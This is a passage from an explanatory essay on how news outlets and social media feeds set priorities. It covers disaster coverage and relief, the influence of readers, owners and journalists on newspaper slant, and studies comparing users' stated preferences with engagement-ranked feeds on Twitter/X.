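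The study's own data provide a good test of the moral reading. It measured competition from other news using news pressure, the number of minutes a typical evening broadcast spent on its first three segments. News pressure reached 16.5 minutes, its highest value of 1995, on the day of the verdict in O.J. Simpson's murder trial. An increase of 2.4 minutes in average news pressure over the 40 days after a disaster lowered the disaster's chance of coverage by about 4 percentage points.

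The casualty formula also applies to news pressure, whose 40-day average ranged from 4.42 to 14.19 minutes. In the regression on all the disasters, each extra minute reduced the chance of coverage by 0.0142, and the coefficient on log deaths was 0.0491. A disaster in the busiest period therefore needed about 17 times as many deaths as one in the quietest period to have the same chance of coverage (exp(0.0142 × 9.77 ÷ 0.0491) ≈ 17). The same calculation gives a ratio of about 3 for disasters during the Olympics.

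Editors had less room in the bulletin for disasters during the Olympics. The Olympics ratio does reveal a priority, since sport displaced coverage of distant deaths, but it doesn't show that editors considered a flood victim's life worth a third as much during the Games. The ratio of 45 could likewise combine many influences, and the regression controlled for only some of them.

Novelty is one such influence. Nearly 2,000 Americans die of heart disease every day, so the headline would be the same every day. Access and pictures also matter. Andrew Natsios, a former head of the American aid agency USAID, noted that famines offer fewer spectacular events to report than earthquakes. Kong and Purves, in *Analyzing Geographic Bias of Newspaper Articles Reporting Global Climate Disasters*, found that British newspapers' attention followed countries' wealth more closely than the disasters themselves.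 Editors might care more about rich countries, but those countries also tend to have more correspondents and better communications.

Usefulness to the audience is harder to measure. *What is Newsworthy?* (Armona, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2024) models a newsroom that acts only in its audience's interest. The newsroom reports an event if knowing about it would improve viewers' decisions by more than the airtime is worth. Viewers already act on their expectations, so a report helps most when the event is surprising. The researchers therefore reject the standard that coverage should be proportional to events, which would require a Los Angeles weather report to give a snowy day the same attention as a sunny one.

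They measured surprise with a formula that weather forecasters use:

surprise = ∫ (*F*(*x*) − 1[outcome ≤ *x*])² d*x*

Here *F*(*x*) is the probability the viewer assigns to the outcome being at most *x*. The second term is 1 if the outcome was at most *x* and 0 otherwise. For an event that either happens or doesn't, the formula reduces to a squared error. If the viewer expects a 5% chance of rain, a wet day scores 0.95², or about 0.90, and a dry day scores 0.05², or 0.0025.

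Armona and colleagues then tested whether surprise could explain apparent biases in American evening news. Between 2003 and 2011, the networks were 10 percentage points more likely to report American military casualties in Iraq than in Afghanistan. But casualties in Iraq were harder to predict. After the researchers controlled for surprise, the gap was −1.1 points and no longer statistically significant. The networks were also 5.4 points more likely to report the unemployment rate when it had risen, but controlling for surprise reduced this gap to a statistically insignificant 2.4 points.

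An auditor who calculated an exchange rate between the two wars without this control could have mistaken a preference for surprising news for a preference for one war. But the researchers don't conclude that the media are unbiased, and a statistically insignificant gap can still be real. Their measure also assumes that equally surprising casualty counts are equally useful for viewers to know, whichever war they come from.

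Nobody has applied this control to the disaster ratios. It might lower them, since viewers may find another flood unsurprising in a country that floods often. Usefulness seems less able to explain why broadcasters favor volcanoes over food shortages. Most American viewers can do little about either except donate or press their government to help, and a slow food shortage may leave more time for help to arrive.

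### Effects on disaster relief

Editors' choices can affect disaster victims even when the editors have innocent reasons for them. In May 1999, a storm in India killed 278 people on the same day that a student shot six classmates near Atlanta. The American networks covered the shooting but not the storm, and the storm's victims received no American government relief. About a year earlier, when there was less other news, a storm in India had killed 250 people. The networks covered it, and two days later the American ambassador declared it a disaster, which released relief.

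Two storms are weak evidence, and comparing relief for covered and uncovered disasters would be misleading because severe disasters attract both coverage and aid. Eisensee and Strömberg therefore used news pressure and the Olympics as instrumental variables, which are factors that change coverage but have no other plausible influence on relief. The Olympics can reduce American coverage of an earthquake in Peru without changing its severity, so if relief also falls during the Games, the loss of coverage is a likely cause.

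Each extra minute of news pressure lowered the chance of coverage by 1.63 percentage points and the chance of relief by 1.19 points. Dividing the second figure by the first gives 0.73, meaning that coverage raised the chance of relief by about 73 points for disasters whose coverage depended on how busy the news was. With both instruments and controls for severity, the estimate was 68 points, with a standard error of about 25. For disasters in general, the likely maximum was estimated at about 16 points, because the largest disasters receive relief regardless of coverage and many small ones never do.

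The main threat to this argument is that big events might distract officials as well as broadcasters. The researchers removed the third of disasters with the highest news pressure each year, and the estimated effect stayed about the same but became less precise. Relief also still fell during the remaining Summer Olympics when they dropped the four most politically charged ones. A disaster during the Olympics had to kill about three times as many people to have the same chance of relief as one at another time.

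Eisensee and Strömberg conclude that news coverage directs extra relief to victims of eruptions and earthquakes at the expense of those in droughts, epidemics and food shortages. But officials also used other information. The American relief office responded to 30% of droughts and 27% of eruptions, although television networks covered only 4% of the droughts. Coverage seems to have changed decisions in borderline cases.

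More recent interviews suggest a similar limit. City, University of London's *16 country study shows how news shapes governments humanitarian aid* (2021) describes interviews with 30 senior policymakers in 16 donor countries. Intense national coverage led the public, campaigners and elected politicians to demand emergency aid, whether or not the crisis merited it. But annual aid budgets do not necessarily follow the news, according to Scott, one of the researchers (*How news coverage influences countries' emergency aid budgets*). Some governments even fund "forgotten crises" because the media have ignored them. Scott warns that correcting for coverage in this way could create a new imbalance if other donors already disregard coverage when they allocate their annual budgets.

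## Whose priorities an outlet's coverage reflects

An exchange rate describes what an outlet covered, but not whose priorities produced the coverage. If a newspaper gives little space to droughts abroad, its owner may have closed the foreign desk to save money, its reporters may find droughts dull, the news agencies it relies on may send few stories about them, or its readers may skip the stories it runs.

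The same ambiguity arises when an outlet changes course. In October 2025 Skydance, the new owner of the American network CBS, made the journalist Bari Weiss editor in chief of CBS News. Michigan Public (2025) described her appointment as a step to appeal to right-of-centre viewers. CJR's *Bari Weiss Goes Mainstream* attributed it partly to Skydance head David Ellison's wish to bring the network closer to his politics. Both may be right. How much the coverage has changed is also unclear. AllSides' *Has CBS News’ Bias Moved Right Under Bari Weiss’ Leadership?* (2026) reports that an expert panel and a public survey again placed CBS News at "Lean Left", its rating since 2017, though such broad categories could miss a modest shift.

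To separate the explanations, researchers look for cases in which one influence changes while the others stay roughly the same.

| Influence | Useful comparison | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Readers | Papers with the same owner in places with different politics | Local journalists and sources differ too |
| Owners | One outlet before and after a sale | Buyers may pick outlets that are already changing |
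| Journalists | One reporter before and after a change of employer | Reporters may move to papers that suit them |
| Sources | Outlets that use more or less agency copy | Outlets with few staff may use more of it |

Most of this research concerns political slant, because votes and party records provide an outside check on it.

### Readers' politics

*What Drives Media Slant?* (Gentzkow and Shapiro, 2010) measured the slant of 433 American daily newspapers by comparing their language with that of Congress. In 2005, Republican members said "death tax" 365 times and "estate tax" 46 times, while Democrats, referring to the same tax, said "death tax" 35 times and "estate tax" 195 times. The researchers selected 1,000 phrases that distinguished the parties well and appeared regularly in newspapers.

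For each phrase, they fitted a line relating how much a member of Congress used it to the share of the member's constituents who had voted for George W. Bush in 2004. The line has an intercept *a* and a slope *b*, which is positive for phrases that members from Republican areas use more. If *f* is the phrase's share of all the uses of these 1,000 phrases in a newspaper, then:

slant = Σ *b*(*f* − *a*) ÷ Σ *b*²

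The sums run over all the phrases. The result estimates how Republican the newspaper's constituency would be if the newspaper were a member of Congress.

The researchers then modelled what a household gets from a newspaper:

benefit = general appeal − γ(slant − preferred slant)² + household's own taste

A household reads the paper if the benefit is positive, and γ measures how much readers dislike a mismatch between the paper's slant and the slant they prefer. The preferred slant depends on the politics of the household's zip code, which Gentzkow and Shapiro estimated from residents' political donations. They compared zip codes within the same market, so a paper's general popularity there could not affect the result. Right-leaning papers sold relatively better in Republican zip codes, and left-leaning papers in Democratic ones. According to the model, the average newspaper would lose about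 18% of its variable profit by moving one standard deviation away from its most profitable slant, but this estimate is rough, with a standard error of 10 points. The papers' average slant was 0.473, close to the most profitable average of 0.460.

Gentzkow and Shapiro compared the influence of readers and owners by modelling each newspaper's slant as the sum of an effect of the local Republican vote, an effect common to all of an owner's papers, and an error. Within states, readers' politics explained 22% of the variation in slant, while owners explained 4%, which was not statistically significant. The slants of papers with the same owner had a correlation of 0.29, largely because owners tend to buy papers in similar places. After adjusting for the state and the local vote, the correlation fell to 0.09.

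To check whether newspapers were following their readers' politics or shaping them, the researchers predicted local politics from church attendance, which a newspaper's slant is unlikely to affect. The estimated effect of local politics on slant hardly changed. Stories from newspapers' Washington bureaus, whose staff mostly live far from their readers, also followed the politics of the home market, which suggests that slant doesn't just come from local reporters sharing their neighbours' views. Slant did not follow the party of the state's governor, as it might if powerful local sources steered the coverage.

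The shares of variation in slant explained by readers (22%) and owners (4%) look small partly because the slant measure is noisy. Among members of Congress, the measure's correlation with their constituents' votes was 0.61, so only 37% of its variation (0.61²) reflected ideology. If the same holds for newspapers, readers explain about three fifths of the real variation in slant (22 ÷ 37) and owners about a tenth. Given its standard error, the owners' share could be anywhere from zero to about 13% of the measured variation.

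Owners can also influence coverage of particular subjects even when their average influence is low. Gentzkow and Shapiro cite earlier research which found that newspapers covered a 1996 telecommunications law more favourably if their parent companies stood to gain from it.

### What happens when a station gets a new owner

The best-known evidence of an owner's influence concerns Sinclair Broadcast Group, one of the largest owners of local television stations in the United States. In September 2017, Sinclair bought the stations of a smaller company, Bonten. In a 2019 study, Gregory Martin and Joshua McCrain used transcripts from 743 stations to compare news broadcasts before and after the purchase. They divided the transcripts into 7.4 million segments of two and a half minutes and estimated each segment's subject with a topic model, which groups words that tend to occur together.

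A simple before-and-after comparison would mix up the effect of the sale with changes in the news. The researchers therefore subtracted the change at other stations in the same markets:

effect = change at purchased stations − change at other local stations

Suppose national politics rises from 10% to 15% of airtime at the purchased stations, and from 10% to 12% at their competitors. The estimated effect of the sale is 5 − 2 = 3 percentage points. This method, called difference in differences, assumes that the two groups would have changed by the same amount without the sale. Their trends before September 2017 were roughly parallel, which supports the assumption.

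Martin and McCrain found that after the sale, the share of coverage devoted to national politics rose by about 3 percentage points, a quarter of its average level, while the share for local politics fell by about 1.5 points. They also adapted Gentzkow and Shapiro's phrase method to television. The purchased stations had leaned slightly left of their competitors, and after the sale they moved right by about one standard deviation of the differences between stations.

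A typical programme with 25,000 viewing households lost about 600 of them under Sinclair, whereas its audience should have grown if Sinclair had been meeting a neglected demand. The loss was not statistically significant, but the margin of error ruled out a gain of more than about 700. Viewers had only a few months to react, so a larger change could have come later.

Sinclair's motive may have been partly financial, because it can broadcast one national segment on all its stations, while a report on a town council is useful to only one or a few. The purchased stations increased their coverage of scandals involving President Trump about as much as their coverage of foreign policy. This pattern fits cost-cutting better than a purely partisan strategy, though cost-cutting is a weaker explanation for the stations' move to the right.

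*Media Consolidation* (Martin, Mastrorocco and colleagues, 2024) examines 216 purchases by the three largest owners of local stations. Mentions of local places and politicians fell by about 10% after Sinclair bought a station, rose by a similar amount after Nexstar bought one, and didn't change significantly after purchases by Gray. The effect of a large group's purchase on local news therefore depends on which group is buying. Viewers responded little in any of the three cases.

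*Does Local News Stay Local?* (Wanner, Hager and Field, 2025) extends the evidence on Sinclair to online video, using captions from the YouTube channels of eight stations that Sinclair bought between 2014 and 2017. Words such as "president" and "federal" were more typical of videos published after a purchase, while "snow" and "school" were more typical of earlier videos. The approaching 2016 election could explain some of this change, but stations that Sinclair already owned in 2015 discussed the national election more that year than stations it had yet to buy did in 2016. Sinclair bought three of the eight stations on the day of the Bonten purchase, so this study is not fully independent of Martin and McCrain's.

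### Why studies of owners disagree

In *Who Owns the Online Media?*, Matter and Widmer (2026) found much larger effects of ownership on news websites than Gentzkow and Shapiro did. They compared which events 4,578 sites in ten countries covered. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average similarity was 0.42 for two sites with the same owner and 0.04 for two with different owners. Sites with the same owner might be alike in other ways, so they also followed the same pairs between 2020 and 2023. A pair's similarity was 0.33 higher when the two sites had the same owner than when they did not.

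*Measuring Organizational Influence on Digital News* (Carragher and Carley, 2026) reached a similar result for 1,364 American sites. It measured the information shared between two sites' choices, meaning how much knowing one site's choices helps to predict the other's. Pairs with the same owner shared about 20 times as much information about which events they covered, and about 40 times as much about their front pages, as they would if ownership were random. These multiples are high partly because unrelated sites share so little. Even sites with the same owner and the same television network typically shared only 12% of the information about which events they covered. After a sale, outlets lost their independence at about twice the rate of comparable outlets that had not been sold.

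Carragher and Carley separated the influence of a site's owner from that of its sources. Two sites with the same owner may share a story because they both use the Associated Press, a news agency that supplies thousands of outlets, so a simple count of shared stories can overstate the owner's influence. The researchers' main measure counts only the overlap that the rest of the media doesn't share. Without this correction, a site's use of Associated Press copy lowered its independence score about three times as much.

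Boxell, Conway and Longuet-Marx (2026), in *Journalist Ideology and the Production of News*, examined 39 changes of ownership at American newspapers and tested whether a newspaper's slant moved towards the average slant of its new owner's other papers. The estimated movement was −1% of the gap, with a standard error of 4 percentage points, which rules out convergence of more than about 7% by the year after the sale.

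Much of this conflict comes from differences in what the researchers measured. Two sites can publish the same report on a factory closure, and so cover more of the same events, without either becoming more conservative. Matter and Widmer suggest that the internet has made such sharing cheap, which could explain why ownership matters more online than it did for printed newspapers in 2005. But sharing doesn't explain why the link between ownership and the tone of coverage was about twice as strong for political events as for others, which suggests that some owners also influence how their sites report politics.

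The medium also matters. Carragher and Carley found that on broadcast television, unlike on the web, a station's network explains more of the overlap in content than its owner does. The buyer's identity probably explains much of the remaining difference. Most newspaper owners may have no political line to impose, in which case the average effect across dozens of sales would be near zero even if a company like Sinclair changed every station it bought. An auditor who wants to know whether a particular owner influences an outlet should therefore study that owner's purchases.

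### Journalists who change employers

Boxell and colleagues mainly wanted to know how much individual journalists matter. They trained a language model on news articles that politicians had shared on Twitter to predict from an article's text whether a Republican or a Democrat had shared it. They then applied the model to nine million newspaper articles from 2013 to 2018 and followed reporters who changed papers.

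When reporters changed papers, their slant shifted on average by 77% of the gap between the old paper's slant and the new one's. It would have shifted by the whole gap if they wrote only what their employers wanted, and not at all if they followed only their own views. For example, a reporter who moved from a paper with an average slant of 0.30 to one with 0.40 would shift by about 0.08. Most of the change happened within subjects rather than through switching to new ones. When the researchers replaced each article's slant with the average for its subject, the shift almost disappeared.

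The remaining 23% does not necessarily reflect ideology, because reporters also keep their contacts, expertise and writing style when they move. In a separate calculation, the researchers attributed 14% of the differences in average slant between newspapers to journalists. They also estimated that if Democrats, Republicans and non-partisans each made up a third of journalists, instead of Democrats being the largest group, average slant would move to the right by only 0.04 standard deviations. Newspapers with a larger share of Republican journalists do lean further right, but this estimate suggests that changing the mix of parties would change coverage little. Following reporters as they move can't show whether owners, editors or readers set the slant that newcomers adapt to.

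### Experiments on news judgement

Published articles show only the stories that journalists chose to write, so some researchers offer journalists stories and see how they respond. In a 2020 experiment discussed in *Journalists may be liberal but this doesn't affect which candidates they choose*, Hassell, Holbein and Miles emailed political journalists about fictitious candidates and randomly varied the candidates' ideology. Most of the journalists were liberal, but they responded to conservative and liberal candidates equally. The researchers attribute this to training and professional norms of balance.

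Journalists surveyed for the same project rated the importance of avoiding ideological bias at 8.5 out of 10, according to Salon's *Not fake news*. Hassell acknowledged there that survey answers can differ from behaviour, which is why the emails are more informative. But the emails tested only one decision, and a reporter could answer every candidate's email and still write about some of them more warmly. AllSides objected that the study covered journalists' initial interest in candidates in local elections, and that its publicity made the finding sound much broader.

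The result also changed before publication. In a talk abstract about a survey and experiment on political reporters and editors, Hassell (2018) reported that reporters were more interested in candidates who shared their ideology and party. The published study found no such preference, so its conclusion would be stronger if another team replicated the finding.

An email experiment that varies one feature shows whether the feature matters, but not how much of another feature would make up for it. A conjoint experiment can measure this tradeoff. The researcher shows editors pairs of invented stories, draws each story's features at random, and asks which story they would run. The weight of a feature is:

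weight = share of stories chosen with the feature − share chosen without it

Suppose each story describes an earthquake that killed either 20 or 200 people, either in a neighbouring country or on another continent, with or without video. Editors choose 60% of the stories with 200 deaths and 40% of those with 20, so a tenfold increase in deaths has a weight of 20 percentage points. They choose 65% of the nearby earthquakes and 35% of the distant ones, so nearness has a weight of 30 percentage points. Because the features vary independently, editors can't be preferring nearby earthquakes just because those more often have video, as they might in real coverage.

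If every tenfold increase in deaths has the same effect, these weights make nearness equivalent to 30 ÷ 20 = 1.5 such increases. A distant earthquake would then need 10<sup>1.5</sup>, or about 32, times as many deaths as a nearby one to have the same chance of coverage.

The calculation extrapolates beyond the two death tolls that the editors saw, so a good experiment would include several more. The weights are also averages, so they can hide opposite preferences among editors. And editors who choose between stories on a screen don't face the travel costs and deadlines of a real newsroom.

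A conjoint experiment doesn't reveal why an editor prefers a story. An editor may reject a story about a distant earthquake out of indifference or because readers would ignore it. Giving readers the same pairs of stories would help separate these explanations. If editors gave nearness much more weight than readers did, readers' wishes would not explain the difference, although editors might still be acting on a mistaken idea of what readers want.

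### Clicks

News websites can measure more directly what readers respond to. Upworthy, an American site known for emotional headlines, showed different headlines for the same story to randomly chosen visitors. In *Negativity drives online news consumption* (2023), Claire Robertson and colleagues analysed these tests, which covered about 105,000 versions of stories that visitors saw 370 million times and clicked 5.7 million times. In a headline of average length, each additional negative word raised the click rate by 2.3%, so a headline that would have drawn 1,000 clicks would draw about 1,023.

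The headlines were for the same story, so the importance of the event can't explain the difference. One word has a small effect, but a site that always keeps the winning headline will gradually become more negative, even if none of its editors prefers bad news. However, the tests compared only the wording of headlines, so they don't show that readers would choose a story about a disaster over one about a rescue.

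It is hard to establish whether editors act on clicks when choosing stories, because important stories tend to get both more clicks and more follow-up reports. In *Clicks and Editorial Decisions* (2015), Ananya Sen and Pinar Yildirim addressed this problem at an Indian newspaper by using data on rain and power cuts, which affect how many people read the news online but not how important a story is. They found that the newspaper's editors extended their coverage of stories that had drawn more clicks at the start.

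Such feedback makes it harder to separate readers' priorities from editors'. An editor who has seen ten reports on distant droughts attract few readers may reject the eleventh without checking any figures, and would probably do the same in a conjoint experiment. The experiment would correctly measure how much weight the editor gives to distance, but the editor would have learned that weight from readers.

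## Asking people what they want and comparing it with what they get

Editors who follow clicks learn which stories readers open, but readers might say they prefer different stories if asked. Researchers can ask in several ways, and the answers depend partly on the method.

| Instrument | What the person does | What it measures | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value questionnaire | Answers questions about general goals | Priorities in life | May not match what the person wants in a feed |
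| Rating of single posts | Says whether she wants posts like this one | Reactions to actual content | Tiring, and misses the balance of the feed |
| Value sliders | Sets a weight for each value | Tradeoffs between values | Depends on which values the list includes |
| Description of an ideal feed | Writes or talks about what she wants | Wishes in her own words | Leaves out things she would care about |
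| Choice between whole feeds | Compares two feeds and picks one | Overall preference | Doesn't show what made the difference |

With any of them, people may also give the answer that makes them look good, such as asking for science news when they would rather read gossip. Researchers call this social desirability bias.

### Questionnaires and sliders

Schwartz's questionnaire has 57 questions, three for each of his 19 values. It scores each value relative to the person's other values, so someone who rates everything as equally important gets scores near zero for all of them. The scores describe what people care about in general, not what they want to see at a given moment. A nurse who cares deeply about other people's welfare may want only comedy after a shift.

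Jahanbakhsh and colleagues gave people both the questionnaire and a set of sliders. Each slider sets the weight of one value from −1 (show less) to 1 (show more). GPT-4o labels how strongly each post supports each value, from 0 to 6, and the tool calculates:

score of a post = Σ (weight of each value × the post's label for that value)

Suppose a user sets caring to 1, dependability to 0.5 and rule conformity to −0.5. A post about neighbours driving a sick man to hospital is labelled 6 for caring and 3 for dependability, so it scores 6 + 1.5 = 7.5. A post complaining about a lenient court is labelled 5 for rule conformity, so it scores −2.5. The first post goes near the top of the feed and the second near the bottom.

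Adding up the values also creates tradeoffs that the user may not have intended. If she gives four values a weight of 1 each, a post that mildly supports all four, with a label of 2 for each, scores 8. It outranks a post that supports only one of them, but as strongly as possible, which scores 6.

In the first experiment, 141 people compared two versions of their own X feed. One kept X's order, and the tool had ranked the other by a value that was important to the participant according to the questionnaire. Participants correctly identified the value-ranked feed in 76% of trials, compared with 50% by chance. Accuracy varied widely by value. It was 90% for caring but 47% for interpersonal conformity, which is no better than guessing.

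In the second experiment, 250 people set the sliders themselves. Later, those who had changed one slider recognised their feed in 73% of trials, and those who had changed more than one did so in 62%. If people guessed at random whenever they couldn't tell the feeds apart, the second group could tell them apart in only about a quarter of trials. Some participants with access to all 19 sliders complained of having too many options.

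These experiments show that the weights noticeably change the feed. They don't show that people prefer the result, because the researchers measured recognition and effort. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues also found almost no correlation (0.06) between the order of posts in the value-ranked feeds and in X's feed, and concluded that X's ranking doesn't reflect the values users want to see. But a random shuffle would also produce a correlation near zero, so this is weak evidence that X's ranking works against those values.

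Among the 47 people who could move all 19 sliders, the average correlation between a person's questionnaire scores and slider weights was 0.39. The questionnaire is therefore only a rough guide to what a person asks for in a feed. An auditor who finds that a feed conflicts with users' questionnaire answers has not yet shown that those users want a different feed.

Slider weights also depend on which values are listed. In *Alexandria*, Kolluri, Su and colleagues (2026) describe a browser extension that reorders X feeds using a library of 78 values. They began with 145 values from six existing lists in psychology and social media research. They removed values that a reader can't judge from a single post, such as diversity of content, and merged values that tended to appear in the same posts.

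In one of their studies, 257 people used the extension, some with the whole library and others with only one of the six lists. People who had only the list containing equality gave it an average weight of 0.50. Those with the whole library gave it 0.07, possibly because they could choose more specific values such as compassion and broadmindedness. An auditor using the first group's answers would conclude that users want much more content about equality, a claim the second group's answers would hardly support.

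Kolluri and colleagues report that some participants wanted content about wealth. The library of 78 values didn't cover it, although Schwartz's shorter list of 19 includes it under "resources".

### Asking about each tweet

Milli and colleagues asked Twitter users about the tweets in their own timelines instead of using lists of values. In February 2023, a browser extension collected the first ten tweets that the engagement-based ranking had chosen for each participant and hid them from view. At the same time, the researchers fetched the first ten from the participant's chronological timeline. On average, the two sets shared about two tweets. The 806 participants could take part up to four times and completed 1,730 usable surveys.

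The survey mixed the two sets in random order. For each tweet, participants rated how angry, sad, anxious and happy the author seemed, and how much the tweet made them feel each emotion. If they considered a tweet political, they also placed it between far left and far right and said how it made them feel about people on each side. For tweets that leaned left or right, they said whether the author was hostile to the opposing side. Finally, for each tweet, they answered "yes", "no" or "indifferent" when asked whether they wanted to see tweets like it on Twitter.

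To compare answers on different scales, the researchers expressed each difference in standard deviations:

effect = (average for ranked tweets − average for chronological tweets) ÷ standard deviation of participants' chronological averages

| | Chronological | Engagement-ranked | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tweets with an angry author | 18% | 26% | 0.47 |
| Political tweets with an angry author | 52% | 62% | 0.75 |
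| Political tweets hostile to the other side | 37% | 44% | 0.24 |
| Tweets participants did not want | 13% | 13% | 0.06 |
| Political tweets participants did not want | 16% | 22% | −0.18 |

The percentages come from the study's supplement. The effects use the full range of answers, and the hostility effect counts non-political tweets as not hostile. In the last two rows, the effect describes how much participants wanted the tweets, so a negative number means they wanted the ranked tweets less.

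By these figures, ranking made angry tweets about 40% more common. Participants felt angrier after reading the ranked tweets (0.27), but also slightly happier (0.12). The ranked tweets made them feel worse about the political side they opposed (−0.17). The researchers also had GPT-4 answer the questions about the tweets' content, and the pattern was similar.

Participants wanted the ranked tweets slightly more than the chronological ones overall, but they wanted the ranked political tweets less. The tweets' anger and hostility are one likely reason, but some participants may have rejected tweets because of the author's politics rather than the author's tone. Milli and colleagues report that about three quarters of the participants leaned left. For these users, ranking raised the share of political tweets that came from the right from 8% to 16%.

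The survey was also long, asking participants for at least ten answers about each of roughly 18 tweets in about half an hour. The researchers excluded the roughly 15% of completed surveys that failed an attention check, which used tweets with obvious political leanings. Tired participants may have answered carelessly in the remaining surveys too. But because the tweets appeared in random order, careless answers would probably shrink the differences between the timelines rather than create them.

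The effect sizes describe Twitter in February 2023 and may not apply to X today. Twitter's algorithm in spring 2023 predicted ten kinds of engagement, and the company has since rebuilt it. The study also took place at an unusual time. Tweets by Elon Musk, the company's owner, appeared 1,387 times in the ranked timelines, about 8% of all places, but 151 times in the chronological ones. The technology newsletter Platformer reported during the study that Twitter had artificially boosted his tweets, which Musk denied.

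### What a feed based on those answers looks like

Milli and colleagues also used the answers to simulate a feed ranked by stated preference. They gave each tweet 1 point for "yes", 0 for "indifferent" and −1 for "no", then kept each participant's ten highest-scoring tweets, breaking ties at random. This feed had less anger, sadness, anxiety and political hostility than Twitter's ranking, and more happiness.

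But the hostility fell almost entirely because the feed dropped tweets from the other side, including those that attacked the reader's own side. Attacks on the reader's opponents remained about as common, so a Democrat would see fewer insults aimed at Democrats but about as many aimed at Republicans. The new feed also did not significantly change how readers felt about either side, compared with Twitter's ranking.

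This drawback may partly reflect how the simulation worked. Each participant had only about 18 different tweets to choose from, and Twitter's algorithm had picked roughly half of them for engagement, so polite tweets from the other side may have been scarce. Participants also said "yes" to about 11 of the 18 on average, more than the feed could hold, so random tie-breaking must have decided many of the places. When the researchers broke ties in favour of tweets without hostility, the feed became much less hostile without showing participants more from their own side.

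### Judging whole feeds

Someone may like each of ten cooking videos and still not want all ten in a row. In *Social Media Feed Elicitation*, Popowski, Wu and colleagues (2026) therefore had 400 Americans compare whole feeds.

Each participant first described an ideal feed in their own words, then produced a second description. One group did this in an interview with a language model that covered the feed's purpose, then its topics, then qualities such as tone. The other group wrote the second description alone, after reading advice to consider similar points. A language model ranked real posts from the social network Bluesky to fit each description, and participants saw their two feeds side by side.

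In the interview group, 48% preferred the feed from the interview, 29% preferred the feed from their first description and 23% were neutral. Participants also wanted to see more of the individual posts in the interview feed. In the other group, preferences split almost evenly, so a second attempt with written advice was not enough to improve the feed.

Popowski and colleagues call the problem an articulation gap. People struggle to foresee the decisions involved in ranking posts, and often notice them only when they see examples. One participant first asked for unbiased, well-sourced news. The description from the interview added a focus on the United States, a calm tone, and lower rankings for posts with no link or too many statistics. An auditor who relied on the first description might approve a feed full of accurate but alarming foreign news, which this person didn't want.

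Participants may also have formed some of their preferences during the interview, because the model suggested options as it asked its questions. This matters less to someone building a feed than to an auditor who wants to know what users wanted before the interview.

*Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* compared young adults' stated preferences with their behaviour. Participants spent one minute scrolling through a mock feed of eight posts and reacting as they normally would. They then divided ten coins among eight different posts of the same types, according to how much similar content they wanted in an ideal feed. They gave significantly more coins to high-quality sources but didn't engage more with those sources in the mock feed.

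The researchers interviewed 20 people who had engaged with low-quality news but had given it at most one coin. To reduce social desirability bias, they asked each person to curate a feed for one of three invented personas: a liberal activist, a young conservative or an undecided 18-year-old. Participants chose from 15 Facebook posts and then compared their feed with one that ranked the same posts by total engagement.

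The posts at the top of the curated feeds came from more credible sources, and participants were generally more satisfied with these feeds. The curated order differed from the engagement ranking more than a random order did. Participants most often cited balance and accuracy as reasons for their choices, and entertainment less often.

Four of the 20 produced something closer to an engagement-based feed. Two did so deliberately because they were thinking like a social media company. The other two wanted trustworthy content but didn't know which sources were reliable.

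Using a persona may have replaced one bias with another, because people choosing for someone else may pick what they think is good for that person rather than what that person wants. The study also can't show how common the gap between answers and behaviour is, because the researchers excluded people without one.

### Are answers or behaviour the better guide?

Supporters of stated preferences argue that people often react to a feed automatically, especially when a post is shocking, whereas answering a question gives them time to consider what they value. One of the young adults recalled liking a conspiracy theory post and then getting a lot of similar content they didn't want.

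Those who trust behaviour over surveys respond that a person can ask for serious journalism without ever reading it. Twitter's own experiments found that people spent more time on the platform with the engagement-ranked timeline than with the chronological one. On this view, people answer surveys as the person they would like to be, and the ranked timeline gives them what they really want.

Nearly half of the participants in Milli and colleagues' audit said entertainment was their main reason for using Twitter, which they would have been reluctant to say if their answers were mostly aspirational. Participants also rated the algorithm's tweets slightly higher overall, but objected to its political tweets in particular. This looks more like a specific complaint than a general attempt to seem serious.

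Some evidence also suggests that answers predict behaviour. Milli and colleagues describe a workshop where 18 experts from seven major platforms agreed that many platforms already use predicted survey answers in their rankings, and that doing so can make users more likely to stay. This would be hard to explain if the answers were only aspirations. However, the claim relies on companies' internal results, and people may keep using a service out of habit.

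Different behaviours can also suggest different preferences, as likes and replies did in Epstein and colleagues' study of X, so anyone who says that behaviour reveals what people want has to specify which behaviour.

An auditor who treats engagement as proof of what people want will usually find that an engagement-based feed gives it to them. Survey answers are a more independent standard, and they are most useful when people judge actual posts or feeds instead of abstract goals.

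The experiments with value sliders lasted a single session, and participants in the larger Alexandria study used their reordered feeds for only ten minutes. Letting people switch freely between both kinds of feed for several months would give better evidence. If they asked for a calmer feed and then abandoned it, the case for trusting their behaviour over what they say they want would be stronger.

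### Feeds that only echo the user

Even if people's answers are sincere, a feed based on them could show people only what they already believe. The simulated Twitter feed moved in this direction by dropping tweets from the other side, but the feeds that the young adults curated mixed left-leaning and right-leaning sources about as much as the engagement-based feed did.

The difference may come from what the researchers asked. The Twitter users judged tweets one at a time, for themselves, and weren't asked what mixture they wanted. A person can reject most individual tweets from the other side and still want some of them in the feed. The young adults composed a whole feed for someone else, and several deliberately included both sides. They also chose from posts that the researchers had selected to cover both sides, which made a mixed feed easier to produce.

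The type of group may also matter. Milli and colleagues contrast their result with earlier research on Facebook that defined groups by race or religion. That research found that ranking by engagement increased users' exposure to their own group, while ranking by stated preference reduced it. Milli and colleagues suggest that favouring one's own political side may be partly a deliberate choice, in which case giving people time to reflect would not remove it.

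Value sliders carry a similar risk, since a user who sets tradition to −1 may rarely see a post that defends it. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues suggest limiting how far users can move a value away from its usual level in the population. They also suggest adding posts that express opposing values but that a broad range of people appreciate. They have not tested either idea. Whoever set the limit would also be deciding part of the exchange rate for the user.

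## How engagement ranking produces priorities that nobody wrote

A user with value sliders decides how much caring makes up for how much tradition, but on X this tradeoff arises because people react differently to posts that express different values. X gives the basic ranking formula in its documentation:

score = Σ (weight of each action × predicted probability that the user takes it)

Suppose likes and replies are the only actions, and a like has a weight of 1. Post A fits the user's values, and the system predicts a 10% chance that she will like it and a 1% chance that she will reply. Post B clashes with her values, and she has a 2% chance of liking it and a 3% chance of replying, probably to object.

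| Reply weight | Score of A | Score of B | Shown first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.10 + 0.02 = 0.12 | 0.02 + 0.06 = 0.08 | A |
| 4 | 0.10 + 0.04 = 0.14 | 0.02 + 0.12 = 0.14 | Tie |
| 10 | 0.10 + 0.10 = 0.20 | 0.02 + 0.30 = 0.32 | B |

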